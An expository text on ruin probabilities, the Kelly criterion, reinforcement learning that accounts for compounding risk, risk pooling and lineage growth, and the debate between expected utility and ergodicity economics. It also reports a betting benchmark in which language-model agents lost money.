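### Is every repeated risk eventually fatal?

Repeating a risk often enough is certain to kill if the hazard stays constant, but not if it halves after every flight, as it did for the drone in the first section. If a robot's hazard starts at 1% and halves after each trip, its chance of surviving for ever is about 98%.

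The robot has some chance of surviving forever if the hazards of its trips add up to a finite number, and here they add up to 2%. If they fell more slowly, as 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on, their sum would grow without limit and the robot would be certain to die eventually. But it would take roughly 10³⁰ trips for its chance of survival to fall to a half, so in this case the certainty has no practical importance.

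*Survival Strategies* (2008) models steady progress in safety with two numbers. The chance of surviving the first year is p, and each later year's chance is the previous year's raised to a power b below 1. The chance of surviving forever is then p^(1/(1−b)). With p = 99% and b = 0.9, the exponent is 10, so the chance of surviving forever is about 90%, the same as the chance of surviving ten years at the first year's risk.

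Backups can lower the hazard too. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider an entity whose copies each face a fixed, independent risk of destruction. They show that even if the number of copies grows only logarithmically with time, there is a positive chance that some copy will always survive. Whether a surviving copy counts as the same agent is a separate question. All these results assume that the hazards are known.

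### Reserves and ruin

An agent can also repeat the same gamble for ever and have a good chance of never being ruined, if the odds are favourable and it keeps its winnings. Suppose a gambler wins one unit with probability p and loses one with probability q = 1 − p, and stops for good at zero. Let r be the probability of ever falling one unit below the present level. This happens if the gambler loses the next round, or wins it and later falls two units, so r = q + p × r². If p is greater than q, the solution is r = q/p. A gambler who starts with u units must fall one unit u times to be ruined, so the probability of ruin is (q/p)^u.

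With p = 0.55, the probability of ruin is 82% for a gambler with 1 unit, 13% with 10 units and 2% with 20. Because the stakes are fixed and the reserve tends to grow, the risk of ruin tends to fall over time. But if the gambler spends everything above 20 units, ruin is certain, because a losing streak long enough to exhaust the reserve will eventually occur. If p is 0.5 or less, ruin is certain whatever the starting reserve.

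Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary, applied this kind of reasoning to insurance in work that began with a thesis in 1903. In his model, an insurer starts with a reserve u, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims of random size at random times. If premiums exceed average claims and very large claims are rare enough, the probability of ruin is at most e^(−Ru). The number R rises with the profit margin and falls as claims become more variable. For the gambler, R is the logarithm of p/q, about 0.2, and the probability of ruin equals the bound.

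Suppose claims follow an exponential distribution, in which small claims are common and large ones increasingly rare, and premiums exceed average claims by 10%. An insurer with a reserve of 10 average claims has a 37% chance of eventual ruin. A reserve of 50 lowers that to about 1%. Doubling the margin to 20% cuts the risk with the smaller reserve to 16%. For claims such as earthquake losses, where a single event can exceed any reasonable reserve, there may be no positive R, in which case extra reserves reduce the risk much more slowly.

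### What a lifetime expectation still permits

Counting rewards over the delivery robot's whole service life corrects its choice of route, but does not make it cautious in general. Suppose it has 10,000 steps of service left on the safe detour and expects to earn 40,000 points. An engineer offers an untested upgrade that would double all its later rewards but might destroy it at once. A robot that maximises its expected lifetime total accepts the upgrade at any risk below 50%. At 49%, the upgrade is worth 0.51 × 80,000 = 40,800 points, compared with 40,000 without it.

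If the engineer makes the offer ten times in a row, doubling the rewards each time, the robot accepts every time. Its expected total rises to about 48,800 points, but its chance of surviving all ten upgrades is 0.12%. A death penalty of 4,300 points, enough to keep a discounting robot out of the crowd, would lower the highest risk the robot accepts on the first offer only from 50% to about 47%. A 1% cap on the risk of death would rule the upgrade out.

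People disagree about whether accepting such a gamble is irrational, but refusing on principle also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of risky choice is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and that each of these is hard to accept. A reckless theory gives up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. A timid theory passes up gains of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. A robot that maximises its lifetime total is reckless if there is no limit to what it could earn. If it instead places an infinite penalty on death, it is timid and will stay in its garage to avoid the risk of going out.

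## Setting stakes when gains and losses compound

The delivery robot could only stake its whole future on the engineer's untested upgrade or refuse it. A gambler can usually stake part of their wealth, and in the coin toss the size of that part determines whether their wealth grows or shrinks. A player who stakes everything each round typically loses about 5.1% of their wealth per round, while one who stakes a quarter typically gains about 0.6%.

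### The best stake for the coin toss

Let f be the share of wealth that a player stakes in each round. Heads multiplies total wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so the growth rate is:

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

Growth per round is largest where 0.1f − 0.2f² is largest. The slope, 0.1 − 0.4f, is zero at f = 0.25. At that stake, heads multiplies wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so one of each multiplies it by 1.0125, or about 1.0062 per round. At f = 0.5, the two factors are 1.25 and 0.8, which cancel, so wealth doesn't grow. Above f = 0.5, wealth shrinks, although every bet still has a positive expected profit.

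*Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) gives a formula for the stake in any bet with two outcomes. It simplifies to the expected profit divided by the product of the possible gain and the possible loss, all per dollar staked. For the coin toss this is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4), which is again 0.25.

A common shortcut approximates the growth rate as the mean return minus half its variance. A dollar staked on the coin earns 5 cents on average, and both results lie 45 cents from that average, so the variance is 0.45², or 0.2025. The shortcut gives g(f) ≈ 0.05f − ½ × 0.2025f², which is largest at a stake of 24.7%, where the growth rate is 0.617% (the exact figure is 0.621%). At full stake it gives −5.1% (exact: −5.3%). The shortcut works because ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2 when x is small, and the shortcut is exact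 in continuous-time models. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, prove a version for an agent whose average return and variance depend on its state, weighting each state's growth by the share of time the agent spends there.

The shortcut of subtracting half the variance from the mean return fails when losses are large. Suppose a player stakes everything on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 60% and loses it otherwise. The mean return is 0.2 and the variance is 0.96, so the shortcut gives a growth rate of −28%. The true growth rate is minus infinity, because the first loss leaves the player with nothing.

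### Kelly's horse race and Breiman's theorem

The rule for choosing stakes that make wealth grow fastest is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956 in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly was working on communication theory and imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire. *A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) restates the result for a gambler who divides all their wealth among the horses in every race. Each race multiplies the gambler's wealth by the share they bet on the winning horse, divided by that horse's probability of winning as implied by the bookmaker's odds.

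If two horses race at even odds, which imply a 50% chance each, but the first wins 60% of the time, a gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run when 60% of it is bet on the first horse and 40% on the second, matching their true probabilities of winning. The gambler's wealth then rises by 20% when the first horse wins and falls by 20% when the second wins, for long-run growth of about 2.0% a race. Staking 20% on the favourite and keeping the rest gives the same result. A gambler who always bets something on every horse can never go broke.

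The growth rate in this game equals the distance from the true probabilities to the bookmaker's, minus the distance to the gambler's. "Distance" here means relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities departs from another. A gambler who thinks the favourite has an 80% chance is further from the true probabilities than the bookmaker, and typically loses 8.1% a race despite being right about which horse is most likely to win.

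In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman proved that this growth-optimal strategy is best in two senses for a long series of independent, identical and favourable bets. The first compares it with any other strategy, including those whose stakes depend on earlier results. With probability one, the other strategy's wealth divided by the growth-optimal wealth converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. If the other strategy is a different fixed stake, the limit is zero. The second is that, as a target level of wealth rises, the growth-optimal strategy has asymptotically the shortest expected time to reach it. In the coin toss, multiplying wealth by 1,000 takes roughly 1,110 rounds at a stake of 25% and 1,480 at half that stake.

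The first result is easy to check for two players who bet on the same tosses, one staking all their wealth and the other a quarter of theirs. Heads multiplies the ratio of the first player's wealth to the second's by 1.5/1.125, or 4/3, and tails multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. These factors average 1, so the expected ratio never changes, but the ratio tends to zero. The player who stakes everything has a 38% chance of being ahead after 10 rounds but only a 4% chance after 100. By then, that player typically has about 0.3% of the other's wealth. Breiman's theorem applies to a long series of bets, and whether an agent should want the fastest growth is a separate dispute.

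Statisticians now use the same theory to test claims. In *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) study a sceptic who bets against a forecaster's claim that the data come from one of a set of distributions. The sceptic's winnings measure the evidence against the claim. Researchers usually took the best growth rate to be the relative entropy between the true distribution and the nearest one in the set. Ram and Ramdas prove that the maximum can be lower, and they construct a case where the usual formula gives a positive rate but no betting strategy can make the sceptic's wealth grow.

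### Deep falls and wrong odds

A player whose wealth grows fast in the long run can still suffer large losses along the way. In the continuous approximation, a player who stakes the Kelly share has a 50% chance of falling to half their starting wealth at some point, and a 10% chance of falling to a tenth of it. In the coin toss itself, the chance of falling to half or below is between 45% and 50%, because the loss that reaches that level usually takes wealth slightly below it.

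Such a fall can be fatal to an agent that needs a minimum to keep going. If a drone firm starts with $100 and must close if it falls to $50, staking 25% of its money each round gives it a nearly even chance of closing. It could instead stake a quarter of whatever it has above $50, starting with $12.50. The excess then rises by 12.5% or falls by 10% each round and never reaches zero, provided the firm can make its bets as small as it likes. The drawback is that the firm initially bases its stakes on only half its money.

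A second weakness is sensitivity to errors in the estimated odds. In the coin toss, raising the estimated chance of heads by one percentage point raises the Kelly stake by 4.5 points. If the coin is fair but the player believes that heads has a 55% chance, they stake 47.5% of their wealth and lose about four-fifths of the possible growth. If they believe the chance is 56%, they stake 52% and their wealth shrinks. An equal error in the other direction does less harm, since a player who believes the chance is 44% doesn't bet and keeps their $100. If players estimate the chance of heads from 100 tosses of the fair coin, about one in seven will see at least 56 heads and stake too much for their wealth to grow.

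Overestimating an investment can likewise be worse than ignoring it. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) simulates a stock that gains 50% or loses a third with equal probability, alongside a bond that pays 5% a round. The stock on its own has no long-run growth, but an investor's wealth grows fastest, at 5.3% a round, when they keep about 20% of it in the stock. If they keep 46% in the stock, growth falls to 4.8%, less than the bond pays.

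The usual answer is fractional betting, which means staking a fixed fraction of the calculated amount, often half.

| Share staked on the coin | Growth per round | Typical wealth after 1,000 rounds, from $100 | Chance of ever falling to $50 (continuous approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (half Kelly) | 0.47% | $10,600 | 12.5% |
| 25% (Kelly) | 0.62% | $49,800 | 50% |
| 37.5% | 0.47% | $10,600 | 79% |
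| 50% | 0% | $100 | 100% |
| 100% | −5.1% | practically nothing | 100% |

Betting half the Kelly stake reduces growth by a quarter and cuts the chance that the player's wealth ever halves from 50% to 12.5%. Betting one and a half times the Kelly stake reduces growth by the same amount but makes halving more likely. A player who is unsure of the odds should therefore err on the low side.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the best fraction of the Kelly stake as s²/(s² + τ²), where s is the true average return divided by its standard deviation and τ² is the variance of the error in the player's estimate of s. In the coin toss, s is 0.05/0.45, or 1/9, and an estimate based on n tosses has a τ² of 1/n, so the fraction is n/(n + 81). A player who has seen 81 tosses should stake half of what the Kelly formula gives for the raw estimate, because staking the full amount would produce no growth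 on average. After 1,000 tosses, the fraction is about 93%.

This calculation assumes that the player can also bet against the coin when the estimate is unfavourable. It also uses the true s, which no player knows, so it is more useful as a guide to how much evidence is enough. *The Axiomatic Trader* notes that a Bayesian who has already shrunk the estimate towards zero would be making the same correction twice by staking half.

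A bettor with a limited number of bets has another reason to bet cautiously. Arcos and colleagues work out how to get the highest return with a required probability of success, and find that the best strategy lies between dividing the money according to the true probabilities and dividing it according to the odds. In the two-horse race, their halfway blend puts 55% on the favourite instead of 60%, which is almost exactly half Kelly.

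In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) recount that the professional bettor Bill Benter used fractional stakes on Hong Kong horse races because his estimates could be wrong, and limited them further because large bets moved the odds. They also tested whether language models could do something similar. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (which newer models have since overtaken), each bet five times through a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season. The score for each matchday was the change in log wealth.

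Every model lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. On the bets they placed, all five models predicted results less accurately than the market. The Kelly stake for a bettor with no advantage is zero, and the rules allowed penny bets, but only a few runs switched to them. In seven runs the agent wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it. One Kimi K2.5 run ended with the agent accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Scoring an agent by log wealth therefore helps little if the agent overrates its predictions or fails to carry out its own staking plan.

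### Why a standard learning program overbets

An agent that knows neither the odds nor the payoffs has to learn from experience how much to stake. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, adjusts a policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. If the reward is the change in wealth, that sum is highest at full stake, because expected wealth after T rounds of staking a fraction f is 100 × (1 + 0.05f)^T. The coin-toss program that Baumann and colleagues trained with PPO staked less than its full wealth, and it typically lost about 1.3% a round, compared with 5.1% at full stake.

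Average-reward learning also favours the full stake, because it takes the expectation across histories before taking the long-run limit, as Baumann and colleagues explain in a later tutorial. Reversing that order would not be enough. Along a single history, average winnings in dollars per round tend to zero at full stake and rise without limit at every stake between 0 and 50%. A program that used only this average could learn to avoid the full stake, but it couldn't tell whether 10% or 25% was better. To compare those stakes, it needs a quantity that stays finite, such as the growth rate.

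### Transforming the returns

If the designer knows that wealth multiplies, the simplest remedy is to reward the program with the change in log wealth. Baumann and colleagues trained their cautious policy this way, and its median wealth after 1,000 rounds was 5,645. A constant stake of 10% would give about the same median, 5,370, so the program seems to have become more cautious than necessary. In some training runs it got stuck at staking nothing.

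Most designers don't know how their agent's rewards evolve, so Baumann and colleagues also developed a way to learn the transformation from data:

1. Record one history of accumulated reward, which in the coin toss is wealth at full stake.
2. Plot the logarithm of each squared change against the level of wealth before it, and fit a smooth curve. The curve shows how large the swings are at each level.
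3. Build a function that is steep where swings are small and flat where they are large, by integrating 1 divided by the typical size of a swing.
4. Train the program on changes in this function instead of changes in wealth.

In the coin toss, the root mean square change at wealth u is about 0.45u. Integrating 1/(0.45u) gives about 2.2 times the logarithm of u, so with enough data the method recovers the logarithm without having it specified in advance. The program trained this way had a median wealth of 17,517, whereas always staking a quarter of wealth would give a median of about 49,800.

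The transformation's shape matters as much as how cautious it makes the program. Baumann and colleagues also tried an exponential transformation common in risk-sensitive learning. With the risk-averse form, the program consistently learned to stake nothing, which avoids losses but also gives up growth.

They then added the learned transformation to REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode, and tested it on two standard control tasks. In the first, a cart must balance a pole. They trained the program with a short pole for 100 steps and tested it with a pole twice as long for 200 steps, where the transformation helped slightly. In the second, a jointed arm must reach a point, and they made one of its links 50% longer after training. REINFORCE with the transformation still worked with the new arm, while ordinary REINFORCE finished with close to the lowest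 possible reward.

These tests are small, with five runs each, and the method needs a whole history before it can learn. It also uses only accumulated reward, although the right transformation may depend on the agent's state. Comparing stakes with a separately fitted function for each would favour the smallest stake. A player who stakes a tenth of their wealth has swings a tenth as large as one who stakes all of it, so a function fitted to that player's history is ten times as steep. Baumann and colleagues avoid this problem in the coin toss by fitting once, at full stake, but in the control tasks their algorithm refits after every episode.

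### Adding a geometric mean to the objective

Sheng and Baumann keep the rewards unchanged and change the objective. Their program maximises (1 − λ) times the usual expected reward plus λ times an estimate of the growth rate. The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary learning.

A true geometric mean would require ratios of accumulated reward, which are misleading when the totals are negative. Sheng and Baumann instead add up the rewards over a short window of N steps, take the Nth root of the sum's absolute value and restore its sign. With a window of two steps, a total reward of 100 counts as 10 and a total of 4 counts as 2, so a rare, very large win has much less influence on what the program learns.

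They tested the method on landing a simulated spacecraft, with a two-step window, and on balancing the pole, with a five-step window. Every value of λ above zero that they tried in the landing task, and most of those in the pole task, gave a better median result than the same algorithm without the extra term. Mean results also improved. Baumann and colleagues report in the tutorial that, with λ = 1, the method also learns to win the coin toss.

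The root of a sum of rewards is only a proxy for growth, and the designer has to tune both λ and N. So far the method works only with a limited set of actions. The supporting theory also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which excludes death. The pole task violates this assumption because dropping the pole ends the episode, so the good result there supports the method but not the theory.

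### Training over repeated rounds

Verbruggen and colleagues lengthen each training episode so that a choice has consequences for the program over several rounds. They leave the reward and the objective unchanged.

In the first test by Verbruggen and colleagues, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky one either doubles or halves it. Let p be the chance of halving. The risky action gives higher expected wealth when p is below 53%, but a higher long-run growth rate only when p is below 37%. At p = 45%, the risky action multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average but by only about 1.07 a round in the long run. The researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. With one decision per episode, it switched to the safe action near p = 53%. As they added rounds to each episode, the switch moved towards 37%.

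Verbruggen and colleagues trained a second program to choose what share of its wealth to invest in a bet that either triples the stake or leaves a fifth of it. They used 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds per episode and rewarded the program with final wealth minus initial wealth. When trained on single rounds, it learned to invest nearly everything or nothing. With more rounds per episode, its choices came close to the Kelly stakes. The Kelly stake is 37.5% when the two outcomes are equally likely.

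This success is puzzling because an agent that stakes everything on any favourable bet still has the highest expected wealth after 20 rounds. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that the program mostly experiences typical histories, since enormous wins become rarer as the rounds multiply. Their loss function may also have helped, because it grows only in proportion to large errors, which pulls an estimate towards the median and away from the mean. If either explanation is right, the remedy depends on the program failing to learn properly from rare wins. A program with far more training, or a different loss function, might return to staking everything.

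Most of the results also come from agents trained for a single value of p. Verbruggen and colleagues trained one program for all values, but it needed more and longer episodes and was harder to stabilise. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the three remedies only on relatively simple tasks. For a designer who knows that gains and losses multiply, the logarithm is still the safest choice, because it makes growth the stated objective instead of relying on a side effect of training.

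### Stakes and the risk of death

Growth-optimal staking maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so it never puts all of an agent's wealth on a bet that can lose the whole stake. Zero wealth has a logarithm of minus infinity, which no possible gain can offset. But the optimal stake can still be very large. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability 99% and loses it otherwise, the Kelly share is 98% of wealth. One loss leaves the agent with 2% of its wealth, which may be too little to keep it running.

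Maximizing expected log wealth can't account for a hazard that doesn't depend on the stake. Suppose each round of the coin toss also carries a 1% chance that the player dies, however much they bet. If death counts as zero wealth, expected log wealth is minus infinity at every stake, so the criterion can't rank the stakes. If the player counts growth only while alive, the best stake is 25% whether the chance of death is 1% or 50%.

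The delivery robot has the same problem in the crowd, because it can't take the direct route with only part of itself at risk. Scoring destruction as the logarithm of zero would make a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk equally bad. An infinite penalty for death has the same effect for a robot that operates forever. To choose between routes with those risks, the designer needs an expected lifetime total, a finite penalty or a cap on the probability of death.

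## Deciding whose average counts

If nothing can replace the delivery robot, it should take the detour, because its destruction in the crowd would end its earnings permanently. If the owner can buy another robot, the same accident costs only the price of the replacement. Deliveries continue, and the average over many robots is a good guide to what the owner receives over time.

### The price of a replacement

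The direct route earns about 8.9 points a step before the owner pays for any replacements, and the detour earns 4. If a new robot costs C points and starts work at once, the 1% risk adds an average of 0.01C to the cost of each 10-step trip through the crowd. The direct route is better when:

(89.1 − 0.01C) / 10 > 4, or C < 4,910

If a replacement robot costs 2,000 points, a fleet of 100 that takes the direct route for 1,000 steps makes 10,000 trips, loses about 100 robots and earns about 691,000 points after replacing them. On the detour, it would lose none and earn 400,000. For each step the owner waits for a replacement, the highest price at which the direct route is still better falls by 4 points. If the wait exceeds about 1,230 steps, the detour is better even when replacements are free.

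A replacement stops "destroyed" from being an absorbing state for the owner, as the workshop did for the drone, so the owner's rewards meet the main condition that Baumann and colleagues set for asymptotic ergodicity. This doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. An owner with one robot at a time gets the same long-run average per robot as an owner with a hundred, as long as the owner can always afford the next one.

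The owner of a large fleet can raise that money more easily. An owner with one robot and no savings needs 23 direct trips to earn the 2,000 points for a replacement, and there is a 21% chance that the robot is destroyed first, which ends the business. A fleet of 100 earns about 8,900 points in each round of trips and loses one robot on average, so its owner can nearly always pay for replacements. After a bad round, the surviving robots keep working while the owner saves up.

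None of this helps the robot that goes into the crowd, which still lasts only 100 trips on average. At the same 1% risk, the direct route is therefore better for the owner and the detour is better for the robot. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a passenger in a self-driving car whose policy completes half its journeys very fast and crashes on the rest. The average reward may be high, but it doesn't matter to the passenger, who is on only one of those journeys. The manufacturer can replace the car but not the person in it, so the crash shouldn't be counted as a replacement cost.

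### Pooling the coin toss

In the robot example, gains add up from trip to trip. Sharing matters in a different way when gains multiply, as in the coin toss that pays 50% on heads and costs 40% on tails. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (Abramowitz, 2025) compares playing this game many times in parallel with playing it many times in sequence. A player who splits $100 into 100 separate $1 bets needs at least 45 heads to make a profit. The chance of that is 86%, compared with a 14% chance of profit for a player who stakes everything on each of 100 successive tosses.

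Several players can get some of the benefit of parallel bets by sharing. Peters's *For to withhold is to perish* describes a rule in which each player tosses a separate coin, then all of them pool their wealth and split it evenly before the next round. If two players start with $100 each, both have $150 after two heads, $60 after two tails and $105 after one of each. Mixed results occur half the time, so the pair almost breaks even over four typical rounds, which multiply each player's wealth by 1.5 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 0.6, or about 0.992.

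| Players who pool | Growth per round | Typical wealth per player after 100 rounds, from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | $0.52 |
| 2 | −0.2% | $82 |
| 3 | +1.6% | $480 |
| 10 | +4.0% | $5,120 |
| No limit | +5.0% | $13,150 |

The expected value is the same in every row. As the group grows, each member's typical wealth approaches it.

In *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, Peters and Adamou (2015) offer an answer to the old puzzle in biology of why a better-off organism should share with a worse-off one. In their continuous model, a lone organism's biomass grows at μ − σ²/2, where μ is its average growth and σ² the variance. If N organisms share equally, the rate rises to μ − σ²/(2N), because sharing divides the variance by N without changing the average. Two cells that share nutrients would benefit even before they evolved a division of labour, so Peters and Adamou suggest that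 the effect may help explain the first multicellular life. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) had earlier analysed players who share their gains after each game.

### What the cooperation argument needs

Sharing helps only if the partners' luck differs. If the correlation between any two players' results is ρ, the group's growth rate approaches μ − σ²ρ/2 as more players join. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of players does no better than two players with independent results, and at a correlation of 1, sharing doesn't raise the growth rate at all.

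The partners must also keep to the agreement. If one tosses heads and the other tails, the winner has $150 and must give up $45. Peters and Adamou acknowledge that the winner would have higher expected wealth by leaving. They answer that the leaver's wealth then grows more slowly, and that if both players keep staking everything, the leaver typically falls behind after about seven rounds. But a gambler could leave with $150 and stop playing, or stake a quarter of their wealth each round and grow at 0.6%, while the pair that stakes everything continues to shrink. The model excludes such choices by assuming a mutation that hard-wires sharing, which is reasonable for cells with a common membrane but not for gamblers or firms.

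Gamblers who can choose their stakes do best by pooling their wealth and staking only part of it. Two players who stake half of their pooled wealth see it grow at 1.2% a round, twice the best rate for one player alone. Milburn and Ringsmuth (2026), in *Coordination without communication*, argue that this is coordination, not cooperation in the strong sense, because the individual's long-term interest doesn't conflict with the group's. That seems right for players who intend to stay. But the interest of a winner who plans to leave soon does conflict with the group's, so the group needs some way to enforce the pooling rule.

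Sharing is free in the model, but Peters and Adamou note that real sharing often needs a circulatory system or an administration, whose cost can exceed the benefit. The wealth of a group of three coin-tossers would shrink if sharing cost more than about 1.6% of it each round. Pooling can still help when one partner has a worse coin. Suppose one player gains 45% on heads and loses 45% on tails. Alone, that player's wealth shrinks by 10.7% a round. A player with the original coin still does better by pooling with them, because the pair's wealth shrinks by only 2.8% a round, compared with 5.1% for the player with the original coin alone.

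*Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) adds that the model describes unlimited multiplicative growth and fits poorly where gains are additive or resources are scarce. If robots earn a fixed amount per trip, pooling doesn't make their earnings grow faster, although a common fund can save them from ruin.

Partners who don't trust each other with everything can share one risk at a time, for a fee. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, calculate the fees at which an insurance contract raises both sides' growth rates. By their formulas, a player with $100 who can't avoid one full-stake toss should pay up to $5.13 for someone else to take it over. A partner who also has $100 should accept any fee above $4.66, so a fee of $4.90 benefits both. A partner with $1,000 should even pay up to $3.99 to take on the toss, since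 it puts only 4% of their wealth at risk. In a simulation of 4,096 agents who could insure only with their four nearest neighbours, all benefited, but lasting rich and poor neighbourhoods formed.

### Lineages in good and bad years

Biologists must choose an average to predict which inherited trait will spread. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. When good and bad years affect the whole population at once, the better measure of success is geometric mean fitness, the constant yearly factor that would produce the same long-run growth.

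Suppose each member of a lineage lives for one year. In a good year it leaves three offspring, and in a bad year it has a 1 in 4 chance of leaving one. The lineage's expected size is therefore multiplied by 3 in a good year and by 0.25 in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally likely.

| | All members share the same year | Each member has its own good or bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly factor | √(3 × 0.25) = 0.866 | (3 + 0.25)/2 = 1.625 |
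| Growth | −13.4% a year | +62.5% a year |
| Typical size after 10 years, from 1,000 | about 240 | about 128,000 |
| Chance of eventual extinction | 100% | 50% from one founder, 0.1% from ten |

A single member has the same prospects in both columns. The lineages differ because, when members face separate risks, the lucky members' offspring replace the unlucky members every year. This works only if the lineage is large enough, as the last row shows.

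Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, modelled the cases in between and found that selection favours less aversion to separate risks than to shared ones. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, illustrates the two kinds of risk with predators, which may take animals one at a time, and a harsh winter, which can kill them all. Robson's model averages across members within each kind of year, then takes the geometric mean across years. If the offspring always spread evenly over two valleys with independent weather, the lineage grows by 18.6% a year, although it would shrink in either valley alone, so spreading out helps the lineage in the same way that pooling helps the gamblers.

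The best choice for a lineage can be worse for each of its members. In an example of Robson's that Okasha discusses, one option gives every member nine offspring or every member one, with equal chance. The other gives each member 8.5 or one, also with equal chance, but drawn separately for each. An individual who wants more offspring should choose the first option. But a lineage whose members do so grows by a factor of 3 a year, compared with 4.75 under the second, so natural selection favours the choice that looks irrational for the individual. Okasha reports the economist Philip Curry's reply that expected utility can still describe the favoured choice if individuals care about their number of offspring relative to the population's average.

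A shared risk slows a lineage's growth more when a larger share of the lineage dies together. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025) prove in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* that deaths in catastrophes reduce growth more than separate deaths at the same average rate, by a factor of −ln(1 − p)/p, where p is the share of the lineage each catastrophe kills. The factor is 1.05 if a tenth die, about 1.5 if 60% die and 4.7 if 99% die. It has no upper limit, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to rebuild the lineage.

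They apply this to a choice between driving and flying, where everyone who flies on a given day takes the same plane. If flying is ten times safer, the lineage grows fastest when 90% of its members fly and 10% drive. A traveller without many close relatives on board should still fly, because flying is safer for that person.

If a lineage can't make its risks independent, it may still be able to expose only some of its members to them. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* models annual plants whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. Suppose germinating seeds multiply by 3 or 0.25, depending on the year, and a tenth of dormant seeds die each year. The plant's numbers fall by 13.4% a year if every seed germinates and by 10% if none does. If 48% germinate, they rise by 5.9%. The calculation is the same as for a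 gambler who stakes part of their wealth.

### Three questions about a loss

A designer can decide whether to use an average over many copies by asking who bears the loss, whether the losses are independent, and whether the survivors can replace what was lost. The table applies these questions to a fleet of 100 vehicles.

| Loss | Who bears it? | Independent? | Can survivors replace it? | What to average |
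|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by destroys one robot | Owner | Yes | Yes | Earnings across the fleet, less replacement costs |
| A crash kills a passenger | Passenger | Usually | No | That passenger's possible futures |
| A faulty update destroys every robot | Owner | No | No | The owner's possible futures, including ruin |

Suppose the only danger is a faulty update, with a 1% chance of destroying all 100 robots in each round of trips. The fleet still loses one robot a round on average, as it did when the risks were separate. But a new fleet costs 200,000 points, which takes 23 rounds to earn, so an owner without savings has a 21% chance of ruin before then, the same as with a single robot. If the owner installed each update on only half the fleet at first, a faulty one would leave 50 robots working, and they could earn the price of the other 50 in about 23 rounds.

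## Choosing between expected utility and long-run growth

A fleet owner who fears a faulty update has many possible futures but will live through only one. Once a designer has decided whose futures count, they still have to combine those futures into a single score for each option. An expected utility theorist assigns a value to each possible future and averages those values, weighted by probability. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters (2019) argues that people should instead choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest over time, an approach its supporters call ergodicity economics. The two methods often recommend the same bet, and their defenders disagree about which explains the other.

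### The St Petersburg game

Maximizing expected utility and maximizing long-run growth both replace an older rule, which was to choose the option with the highest expected payout. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which this rule fails. In the usual version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The probability halves whenever the prize doubles, so each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. Someone who followed the rule would pay any price to play, even though three games in four pay $4 or less.

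Daniel Bernoulli offered a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox in 1738. He argued that the value of an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to a person's wealth, so utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. A person with this utility function and $1,000 should pay at most about $11 to play the game, and a person with $1 million about $21. Bernoulli added that the square root of wealth would also work as a utility function.

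The St. Petersburg game can't show which theory is right, because its paradox can be resolved in many ways. In *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, Rao (2021) points out that most economists care little about the game, and that one way to resolve the paradox is to assume the player doubts the casino's ability to pay. For example, if the casino can pay no more than $1,048,576, the expected prize is only $21.

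### Peters's argument

The case for growth, which Peters also made with Gell-Mann, runs as follows:

1. A person lives one life, in order, and bears the consequences of earlier choices.
2. Expected wealth is an average over outcomes that exclude one another. A person could collect that average only by sharing with copies who got the other outcomes.
3. When gains and losses multiply, this average does not describe what happens to the person over time. In the coin toss that pays 50% or costs 40%, it rises while a typical player's wealth shrinks.
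4. The person should therefore compare growth rates. The right measure depends on how wealth changes: dollars per month for wages that add up, and the change in the logarithm per month for savings that compound.
5. Unlike wealth, this growth rate is ergodic, so its expected value does describe what happens to the person over time.
6. Maximising the average change in log wealth is the same calculation as maximising expected logarithmic utility. Bernoulli traced the logarithm to people's feelings about money, but it follows from the way wealth multiplies.

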